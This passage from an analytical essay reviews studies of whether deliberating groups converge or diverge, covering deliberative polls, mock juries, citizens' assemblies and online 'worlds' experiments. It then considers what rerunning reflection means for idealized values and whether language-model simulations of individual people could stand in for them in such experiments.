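| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 0.005 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 0.005 | 48.5% |

These figures are all small. A group of 20 would show slightly more homogenisation than the average if two members, at opposite ends of the scale, each moved a tenth of its length towards the middle. The negative figure for polarisation means that groups moved slightly towards the centre on average. Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing arguments rather than giving in to social pressure.

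The table is good evidence that discussion needn't make people conform or push them to extremes. It is weaker evidence that people weighed arguments, because opinions that changed at random would also produce averages near zero. Luskin and colleagues point out that opinions did change, with the average person moving by 0.203 on an issue and the average group by 0.092. But people answer the same question differently on different days, which accounts for some of the individual movement. And if 15 people each moved by about 0.2 in unrelated directions, their average would still move by about 0.05, which is more than half of the average group's movement. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and suggests that standard measures of polarisation may miss how opinions rearrange as a result.

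Did the groups in a poll move closer together or further apart? Neither homogenisation nor polarisation answers this. If every group in a poll moves from about 0.60 to about 0.58, each one has moved towards the centre, but the distances between them haven't changed. Homogenisation within groups is ambiguous too. Suppose opinions within groups of 15 start with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that the groups' averages have one of about 0.065. Discussion then lowers the figure within groups by 0.013, to 0.237. Two quite different things could have happened:

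- Everyone in the poll moved a little closer to everyone else. The standard deviation of the groups' averages would then fall slightly, to about 0.061.
- Each group developed a slight consensus of its own, while opinions across the whole poll stayed as varied as before. The standard deviation of the groups' averages would then rise to about 0.10, more than half as much again.

So the groups may have diverged substantially from one another even though the effect inside them looks negligible. The data are public, and randomly regrouping participants within each poll would show whether the groups did diverge.

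### Whether the luck of the draw matters

Cynthia Farrar, Donald Green and colleagues came closer to measuring g in three experiments, which they ran in the United States in 2004 and 2005 with 3,128 people in 330 randomly assigned groups. J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* summarises the experiments. The first was a one-day deliberative poll on economics and national security. The other two also varied the size of the groups, how active the moderator was, and whether participants learned each other's survey answers.

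The average opinion in a group affected its members' later opinions on only four of 34 questions. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would typically produce one or two such results, and four or more about 9% of the time. Group size, the moderator's role and publicising people's answers made no difference.

A lack of significant results can mean that an experiment was too small. Random groups of nine or ten don't differ much, so being in one group rather than another changed a person's environment only slightly. By a rough calculation, experiments of this size would usually have detected a g of 0.3 but would often have missed one of 0.1. So g was probably below 0.3. If b is about 0.7, b + g would then be below 1, which means discussion didn't magnify the chance differences between groups.

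The conclusion is less certain if the true b is higher. Careless or hasty questionnaire answers weaken the measured link between a person's first and final answers, so b could appear to be 0.7 when the person's real opinion had hardly changed. With a true b of 1, even a g of 0.1 would make groups diverge, by 10% a day if each further day of discussion had the same effect. Results from one day of discussion can't distinguish that growth from no growth.

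### Like-minded groups

In the summer of 2005, liberals from Boulder and conservatives from Colorado Springs met in ten groups, mostly of six people, each drawn from a single city. They discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, report that the liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. In the working-paper version, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie add that the division between the two cities grew significantly, while opinions within each group became less diverse.

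In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) found that participants' anonymous opinions also became more extreme and more alike, which suggests that people were not only keeping up appearances in front of their neighbours.

This looks like the rule with two attractors, in which runs on either side of a boundary move apart, but the groups' starting points were more than slightly different. People in Boulder and Colorado Springs held different views before they met, and they probably also heard different arguments when they did, since a room full of liberals will think of more reasons for civil unions than against them. Some of the divergence could therefore be a response to new but one-sided arguments, as if one run had been given Singer's essay and another only the reply to it. The study also had only 63 participants, and it compared their opinions before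 and after a single meeting, so it can't show whether the groups would have settled at their new positions or kept moving.

Together with the deliberative polls, the Colorado study suggests that the mix of people in a group matters a lot when it is lopsided but little when it is balanced. But the two formats also differ in other ways. Luskin and colleagues stress that deliberative polls draw random samples, assign participants to groups at random and don't ask for a collective decision. They also stress that a design that seeks consensus will almost inevitably make opinions more alike. A cleaner test would keep a deliberative poll's briefing, experts and instructions, and assign some participants to mixed groups and others to like-minded ones.

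### Mock juries

A jury has to reach a joint verdict, so each one produces a single endpoint. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens. Jurors first judged alone how much a defendant should pay, and then deliberated. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier figures. Schkade and colleagues call this a severity shift and attribute it to a rhetorical asymmetry that favours arguments for higher awards.

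With about six people on each jury, that makes many parallel runs. But the severity shift is common to the runs, like the higher ratings that groups of language models gave in moral dilemmas, so it doesn't show whether juries agreed with each other more than individuals did.

The correct baseline for the spread of verdicts is again a random regrouping, this time of the jurors' first judgements into imaginary juries that never talk. Comparing verdicts directly with individual judgements would be misleading. Suppose individual judgements follow a bell curve, and each jury adopts the median of its six members' figures. The verdicts would then have a standard deviation only 0.46 times that of the individual judgements, because extreme opinions rarely decide a median. If the observed ratio were 0.7, the verdicts would be about 1.5 times as spread out as those medians, so deliberation would have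 pushed the juries apart. A researcher who compared the verdicts only with individual judgements might conclude that deliberation had brought people together, because the verdicts would still vary less than the individual judgements.

Whether deliberation appears to magnify disagreement between juries also depends on the scale. Suppose one jury's median is $100,000 and another's is $300,000, and deliberation doubles both. The gap grows from $200,000 to $400,000, but the second jury still awards three times as much as the first. A defendant would care about the dollar gap, but a researcher studying disagreement should probably use a logarithmic scale, on which the gap stays the same.

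### Two assemblies in England

Whole citizens' assemblies would be a more natural comparison than small groups or mock juries, because their members deliberate for longer and make recommendations together. In October and November 2015, academics and the Electoral Reform Society, a British campaign group, ran two assemblies on devolution, the transfer of powers from central government to the regions. Assembly North met in Sheffield and Assembly South in Southampton, each over two weekends.

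According to Public Sector Executive's *Calls for citizen assemblies to encourage democratic participation in devolution*, Assembly North voted for an assembly covering the whole of Yorkshire, modelled on those of Wales and Scotland, with the power to raise taxes and make laws. Assembly South voted for a directly elected body covering Hampshire and the Isle of Wight. Southern Policy Centre's *Assembly South report* (2016) gives its conclusion in conditional terms, as what members would want if there were to be a new body. So the two assemblies had something in common, but they weren't runs of the same deliberation, and the participants were only one of the differences:

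- **Politicians.** Eichler (2016) reports that the Sheffield assembly consisted entirely of members of the public, whereas a third of the Southampton assembly were local politicians.
- **Size.** Eichler gives 45 members for each, but Local Government Association's *Case study* gives 32 for Assembly North. The larger number may have been the target.
- **Place.** Each assembly considered its own region, so the options on boundaries couldn't be the same.
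- **Politics.** Just before Assembly North met, local leaders had agreed a provisional devolution deal for the Sheffield area with the government, and members discussed whether a new regional body should be part of it.

The organisers created some of this difference deliberately. University of Westminster's *Democracy Matters* explains that they wanted to test two models, one with citizens only and one that mixed citizens with politicians, as earlier assemblies in Canada and Ireland had done. But they tried each model in a different region, so nobody can tell whether a difference in the results came from the politicians or from the place. Separating the two effects would take at least four assemblies, one of each kind in each region.

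A researcher who compares only two assemblies, even perfectly matched ones, gets a single distance between their results and can't tell whether it is typical. Pairs of assemblies that share a place, a question and a format seem to be rare, probably because organisers who pay for a second assembly usually want to hear from a different public. For the charity question, 90 people from one town could form three assemblies of 30, with the same timetable and the same speakers on video. That would still give only three distances, but researchers could compare them with a baseline made by randomly regrouping the members' private opinions.

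### Separate populations

Online experiments can include many more people, but they remove nearly all of the deliberation. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts had 14,341 people listen to unfamiliar songs from a list of 48, rate them and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest could also see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

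Salganik and colleagues randomly divided the second set of visitors among eight "worlds". All songs started with no downloads in each world, and visitors saw only their own world's download counts. The worlds were therefore as close as researchers are likely to get to exact reruns of a society's choices.

To measure how unpredictable success was, the researchers calculated a song's share of all downloads in each world and averaged the differences between pairs of worlds. Two worlds would differ a little even if nobody influenced anybody, since different people visited them. For a baseline, the researchers randomly split the visitors who had seen no counts into two populations, measured the differences, and averaged over 1,000 splits. The worlds with counts differed significantly more than this baseline. They differed even more in a second experiment, where the site listed songs in order of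 popularity, which strengthened the signal.

Still, the songs that did best among independent listeners rarely did badly anywhere, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The moral equivalent would be finding that every society rejects torture for fun but that societies differ unpredictably over most other things.

In a later study, *Leading the Herd astray*, researchers deliberately changed the starting point of a market with 12,207 participants by reversing the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

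Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the same design to political and cultural opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. In their first experiment, 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans in ten worlds said whether they agreed with up to 20 statements. The researchers chose unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and licences for jurors, on which few people had settled views. In eight worlds, the colour of each statement showed which party's supporters had been more likely to agree with it so far. Participants in the other two worlds did not have this information.

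On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In one world, most Democrats supported a statement about students' character while Republicans opposed it, and in four other worlds the parties took the opposite sides. The positions of the first ten people explained about 45% of the variation in how the parties later lined up, while the positions people took without any influence explained about 3%.

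Macy and colleagues compared the worlds with a random-regrouping baseline, splitting the 463 independent participants into two worlds 1,000 times. They define partisan alignment as the share of Democrats who agree minus the share of Republicans who agree. Alignment differed by an average of 0.28 between two worlds with influence. They report a baseline of only 0.006, but that can't be the average size of the difference, because each half would contain about 115 people from each party, and chance alone should make two such halves differ by 0.06 or 0.07. The published number may be a misprint, or an average in which positive and negative differences cancelled out. The influence worlds still differed by roughly four times as much as chance would explain, so the main finding stands.

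Someone in one of these worlds would have had no reason to suspect how arbitrary the result was. The parties' positions looked as orderly as real ideologies, and the disagreement between the parties was more than twice as large as it was among people who answered independently. Only comparing runs revealed the arbitrariness, as in the language-model debates whose verdicts depended on the speaking order.

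Both experiments demonstrate path dependence, where early accidents have lasting effects on the outcome. They don't show that reflection is path-dependent, because participants heard no arguments and reacted only to other people's choices. Macy and colleagues also picked issues on which people had weak opinions, and they suggest that an issue with enough appeal of its own can resist social influence. To test whether arguments have the same effect as popularity, a researcher could put the charity question to ten worlds of 200 people, showing earlier participants' conclusions in five and only their arguments in the other five.

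### Hours and days

All of these deliberations were short. A deliberative poll takes a few days at most, and Farrar and colleagues' participants had one discussion in the morning and another in the afternoon. The two English assemblies met for two weekends. Macy and colleagues' participants only filled in a questionnaire.

Luskin and colleagues accept that a few days of discussion can hardly undo the effects of a lifetime, so the groups may agree or disagree at the end mainly because of what their members believed at the start. Most of the studies also measured opinions only before and after discussion, so a gap that grew might still have closed later. Many people who change their minds about something as important as how much they owe to strangers take months or years to do it, mostly away from any group.

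## What the results can say about idealized values

Suppose researchers could run the woman's deliberation a thousand times, for as many years as each run needed, and every run ended with her giving away 20% of her income. According to idealizing subjectivism, she would then have a reason to give 20%. On this view, something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would have certain attitudes towards it, such as wanting or endorsing it, after an ideal process of reflection. The "because" means that ideal reflection makes the thing valuable for them, rather than detecting value that was already there.

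Perturbation experiments seem well suited to this view because they test where reflection leads. But a researcher has to choose which kind of reflection to run, and it is hard to say which kind is ideal.

### Choosing a procedure

*Whose expected value?*, a post on how people in the effective altruism movement reason about doing good, cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith for the claim that there is probably no unique, privileged process of reflection. He begins by observing that people's values aren't stored anywhere in finished form. If the woman were a robot programmed to "maximise donations", engineers could make her cleverer and better informed while checking that the instruction stayed the same. But her actual values are a tangle of feelings, habits and half-formed principles, which reflection is supposed to make coherent. So nobody can identify the right procedure by checking that it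 leaves her values unchanged.

Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments but turns most of its readers into egoists, and the woman learns that it would do the same to her. If ideal reflection includes reading everything, she ends up giving nothing. If it leaves out books like this one, she may still give a lot. After reading the novel, she would call the change insight whether it was insight or brainwashing, so her judgment can't settle which it was.

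Carlsmith considers three ways a person could choose a procedure for reflection. The first is to look for a neutral standard, such as full information. This would correct her factual mistakes, but it wouldn't settle how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition, or whether she should trust her calm judgements over her emotional ones. The second is to use the procedure she currently prefers, but she may be torn between several, and some people would prefer one that protects their present beliefs from all further evidence. The third is to use the procedure she would prefer after ideal reflection, which is circular. Requiring that she approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help much, because successful brainwashing would also pass that test.

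He concludes that choosing a procedure is partly choosing values, but he doesn't think this makes reflection useless. A person can treat her various idealized selves as advisers, and they may agree about a great deal.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, tries to answer a related objection from David Enoch. Enoch argues that it makes sense to change a watch's battery before checking the time because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct and a new battery would be pointless. He therefore asks why we should improve a person's desires first if those desires make things valuable for her.

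Sobel replies that information shows people what their options are like. People comparing ice creams should clean their palates between flavours, even though their favourite depends only on what they like. He makes this argument about a person's own well-being but thinks it extends to reasons for action. His argument is a good reason to include accurate information in the reflection procedure about what a charity achieves and what living on less money would be like. It helps less with the conflict between a simple principle and an intuition, which can persist even when the woman understands both perfectly. Some procedures are therefore better than others, but several plausible ones probably remain.

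### Spread within and between procedures

Suppose the woman reflects by reading alone, and three runs from slightly different starts end at 19, 20 and 21%. Three more runs, in which she debates with copies of herself, end at 39, 40 and 41%. The average distance between runs is 1.3 points within each procedure and 20 points across the two. A researcher who used only the first procedure would correctly report that slight changes to the start hardly matter, but would miss the largest source of disagreement, which is the choice of procedure.

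A perturbation experiment measures disagreement between procedures only if the researcher varies the procedure too. Some of the studies above did this in a limited way, for example by changing the speaking order in a debate or the weight a simulated reasoner gave to simple theories. A fuller experiment could run each combination of five procedures and ten starts ten times, for a total of 500 runs. The researcher could then estimate how much of the variance comes from the procedure, how much from the start and how much from chance events during the run. She could also check whether the start matters more under some procedures than others.

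The share of the disagreement due to the procedure would depend on which five procedures she picked. Random seeds come from a known distribution, but there is no neutral population of procedures to sample from, and adding one that included the egoist novel could greatly increase the disagreement. Reporting each procedure separately would be more informative than giving one overall figure. She could also ask the deliberators in advance which procedures they would accept as fair ways to make up their minds. Their answers would show whether the disagreement was confined to procedures that hardly anyone would choose, though they wouldn't settle which procedure is ideal.

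### From convergence to moral truth

If runs from very different starts all reached the same conclusion, their agreement might be taken as evidence that the conclusion was true. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* examines a historical version of this argument. Michael Smith argued in 1994 that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, and that the best explanation is that people are using reason to discover moral truths that aren't obvious. Michael Huemer has since pointed to the long decline in support for slavery, torture and racial segregation in many countries. Physicists who initially disagree also tend to agree eventually, and the usual explanation is that there are facts for them to discover.

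Hassan accepts the historical trend for the sake of argument, but replies that people often come to agree for reasons unrelated to truth. A skilled speaker can win with a bad argument. People may also fear standing out. In a 1936 experiment by Muzafer Sherif, people in a dark room at first gave very different accounts of how a spot of light seemed to move, but their accounts converged once they had to describe the movement to the group. And people sometimes agree with an argument because they lack the information or social standing to object.

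Rerunning a single reasoner removes only some of these influences. The transmission chains, for example, would have converged on the learners' shared prior no matter how mistaken it was.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) raise a problem that would remain even if nobody was careless or afraid to disagree. They ask whether reflective equilibrium is a good way to investigate morality if moral truths aren't of our own making. Suppose someone is calm, well informed and confident that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this would have to count as a considered judgement under the standard method. She might then find principles that fit it and reach equilibrium without giving it up, and a hundred runs from this start could all produce the same result.

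Defenders of the method compare someone who follows it and reaches an unreasonable conclusion to a scientist whose commitment to creationism makes his findings unreasonable, even though he seems to follow scientific procedure. That may be a fair defence, since no method can correct every bad starting point, but defenders who make it concede that following the procedure doesn't guarantee a reasonable conclusion. One remedy is to admit only judgements that the person is justified in holding. A researcher would then have to decide before the first run which starts were justified, and much of the result could depend on that decision.

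Convergence can still be some evidence that a conclusion is true, depending on how likely the runs would be to converge on it if it were false. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the best arguments support giving 20%. If they do, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the runs will agree on 20%. If they don't, she thinks there is still a 60% chance, because the runs all use one model with one set of biases. Agreement should raise her confidence only from 50% to 60%. With reasoners from very different backgrounds, the chance of mistaken agreement on 20% might be only 10%, and the same result would raise her confidence to 90%. These numbers are invented, and someone like Bernard Williams would object to the whole calculation. Williams thought that the way things are can explain why scientists come to agree, but would not explain why people came to share an ethical outlook,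 if they did.

### From convergence to authority

Even if no moral truth is independent of what people value, convergence might still show the woman what she ought to do. The conclusion would come from her own starting point and would not be an accident of the order in which she read things. She already defers to better-informed versions of herself, for example when she postpones a large donation until she has read about the charity.

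*Whose expected value?* turns this kind of deference into a rule for beliefs about how good an action's results would be. Let E*[X] be the value that an ideal reasoner with the woman's evidence would expect from action X. She should expect more value from X than from Y if and only if she expects E*[X] to be higher than E*[Y]. She needs only an opinion about what the ideal reasoner's answer would probably be. According to the post, however, if "ideal" has no definite meaning, her own expectations may become less definite too, perhaps so much that she can't tell which action is better.

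Carlsmith's main objection to giving the idealized self this authority would apply even if every procedure produced the same result. A mind that had absorbed all the relevant information would be very different from the woman's. It might tell her to spend her salary on something she couldn't understand, and assure her that she would approve if she could. That she would become a person who approves is one more fact about her, and she still has to decide how to respond to it. Likewise, she could know that the novel would make her an egoist and still have to decide whether to read it.

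This objection is strongest when reflection has changed her greatly. If her idealized self has only learned that her charity achieves nothing, it would be strange for her to refuse to listen, because she wanted her donation to help people. Some philosophers and forum writers therefore prefer a series of small steps, in which each version of her approves the next. That would probably make the final version easier to trust, although a long series of acceptable steps could still end somewhere she would now reject.

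A person who has no idea what she values could reasonably argue that she has nothing to lose by deferring. If all the procedures agree, she gets the right answer, and if they don't, every answer is equally good. But if the woman is already convinced that she must help her sister, she could lose something she cares about by deferring to a process she doesn't understand.

### From divergence to arbitrariness

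Now suppose that the runs end anywhere from 10% to 30%, depending on which argument the woman read first. Her choice of 10% then looks arbitrary. She agreed beforehand that the order was irrelevant, yet she would have rejected any reason she can give for choosing 10% if she had read the arguments in the other order. Critics of reflective equilibrium make the same complaint.

The complaint holds for the exact percentage, but not for the conclusions that all the runs share. Every run ended with the conclusion that she should give at least a tenth, so she can't use reading order as an excuse for giving nothing. Carlsmith similarly says that his possible idealized selves might disagree about a lot, but that probably not many of them would devote their lives to eating bricks.

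The cause of the divergence matters too. T. M. Scanlon suggests that when two people reach different equilibria, they should find where they parted and ask whether one of them made a better decision there. With recorded runs, the woman could do this directly. She might find that in the 10% runs she overlooked how little her family would notice the money. Correcting that mistake might bring the runs together. If she found no mistake at any point where the runs diverged, she would have better grounds for calling the difference arbitrary.

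Even then, she could be justified in holding the view she reached, as defenders of reflective equilibrium maintain. Few people who are attached to the town where they grew up think they should care about it less because they could have grown up elsewhere. This defence is more convincing for personal attachments than for a judge's sentence that would have been different if the lawyers had spoken in another order.

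### From several clusters to no true values

"True values" can mean two things here. If half the runs end near 10% and half near 30%, the inference that the woman has no true values for reflection to find is much weaker under one meaning than under the other.

"Idealized values" can mean objective moral truths. Many philosophers accept that if rational and fully informed people would still disagree about fundamental moral questions, then there are no objective moral facts. Hassan calls this the Convergence Thesis and notes that McGrath rejects it. One cluster could be right and the other wrong, even if nobody in the second could discover the mistake. But if careful reflection leads to the wrong cluster half the time, it is harder to explain how anyone knows that she is in the right one. Clusters therefore challenge the claim that people can find moral truths more than the claim that such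 truths exist.

Even those who accept the thesis need more than one pair of clusters. Hassan uses almost the same example and says that a single fundamental disagreement about whether to give 20% or 30% of one's salary to charity would not undermine moral realism. The disagreement must also survive full information and a willingness to change one's mind. Almost no runs so far have met that standard, and runs that stop too early can form clusters that further reflection would remove.

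"True values" can also mean whatever this particular woman really values. If the result of her reflection is what makes something valuable for her, and her reflection has two equally good results, then there is no fact about whether 10% or 30% is correct for her. The inference is much stronger here, but it covers only the points on which the clusters differ. (Coherent extrapolated volition allows for this by having the AI act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree.)

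Scanlon replies that both conclusions may be reasonable. The judgement that two equilibria are equally justified can itself be objective, and it doesn't imply that any view is as good as any other. Freivogel's simulated reasoners suggest a similar pluralism, with several possible endpoints but far fewer than the possible starts. The woman could then give either amount without making a mistake. A government or an AI acting for her would have less freedom, because it would still need a fair way to choose between her two possible selves, and people could reasonably disagree about what was fair.

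### Language models as stand-ins for people

All four inferences assume that the runs show how the person herself would reflect. Since nobody can return a person to her starting point and have her reflect again, the practical alternative is to give a language model information about her and let it reflect in her place.

The best-known early test is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if a person repeated 80% of her answers, her simulation would match about 68% of her answers.

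A larger set of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies with members of an American panel and with simulations built from each member's earlier survey answers. Over 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers averaged only about 0.2, which accounts for about 4% of the variation among people. The simulations' answers also varied less than the people's did. Detailed personal information improved the simulations' predictions of how people differed from one another, but not by much their predictions of exact answers or of the average.

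These results conflict less than they seem to. A simulation can match many survey answers by giving the popular ones, but that doesn't raise the correlation across people, and the 2025 studies included new experiments as well as familiar kinds of questions. Newer models may do better. But both projects compared answers to surveys and short experiments, not views reached after long reflection. A simulation could reproduce the woman's present opinions perfectly and still revise them for different reasons than she would.

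Shared training could make the simulations agree too much. An interview records only what a person said, so the model has to supply the rest of her reasoning from what it learned in training. If the transcript has 10,000 words and the reflection adds 50,000, the model will end up working mostly from its own text. Simulations of a devout conservative and a secular socialist might start with the right opinions and gradually arrive at the same balanced compromise, even if the real people would not.

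Sensitivity to prompts could make the reruns differ too much. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a model's verdicts can depend on whether its instructions appear in the system prompt or in the user's message. People receive no system prompt, so this variation corresponds to nothing in the person being simulated.

The two errors can also offset each other. Suppose the variance among real people's endpoints is 100, with 80 from lasting differences between them and 20 from accidents during reflection. Among the simulations, 30 comes from differences between the people and 70 from prompts and random word choices, so the total is also 100. A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that the simulations were very accurate, although they had lost most of the variance due to lasting differences between people.

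### A validation study

Researchers could test whether simulations can replace people in a perturbation experiment by applying the same perturbations to both. The study might use 600 people and the charity question.

1. Interview each person at length about her moral views, family, work and past decisions, and build a simulation from the transcript.
2. Randomly assign half the people to read Singer's argument first and half to read the argument from relationships first. Give everyone a month to reflect, and record their views each week.
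3. Run every simulation 20 times in each order, with several prompt formats, and publish the results before looking at the people's answers.
4. Give another group evidence that the charity achieves very little, which ought to change their answers, and do the same with their simulations.
5. Ask a further group the same questions twice without new arguments, to see how much people's answers vary anyway.

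Some participants should skip the interview, because two hours of talking about one's values is itself a form of reflection and could change the result.

The main comparison would look something like this, with invented results in percentage points of income.

| | People | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of reading order | 4 | 9 |
| Standard deviation of endpoints within one order | 12 | 7 |
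| Effect of order on people whose simulations were most sensitive to it | 5 | 16 |
| Effect of order on people whose simulations were least sensitive to it | 3 | 2 |

These simulations exaggerate the effect of order and understate the variety of people's conclusions. For a fair comparison, the researcher should randomly choose one run of each simulation and calculate the standard deviation across those runs. Averaging each simulation's 20 runs first would remove chance effects from the simulations' endpoints but leave them in the people's endpoints.

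The last two rows show whether the simulations identify who is easily swayed. Each person reads the arguments in only one order, so the researcher would divide people into two halves according to how much their simulations shifted, then measure the average effect within each half. With 150 people per order in each half and a standard deviation of 12, the standard error of the difference between the two effects is about 2 points. The observed difference of 2 points could easily be chance, but it is too far below the predicted 14 for chance to be a plausible explanation of the gap. These simulations would be a poor guide to whether a particular woman's conclusion was stable.

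The researcher should repeat the analysis with models from several companies, and with simulations given only a person's age, sex and education. If the interviews add nothing to those basic facts, the simulations describe a type of person rather than the individual. If every company's model makes the same errors, averaging their answers won't remove them.

Good results would justify using simulations for similar questions and similar lengths of reflection. Researchers could compare accuracy after a week, a month and a year to see whether it declined as more of the reasoning came from the simulations. They would have no human results to check the simulations against beyond the length of the longest human run.
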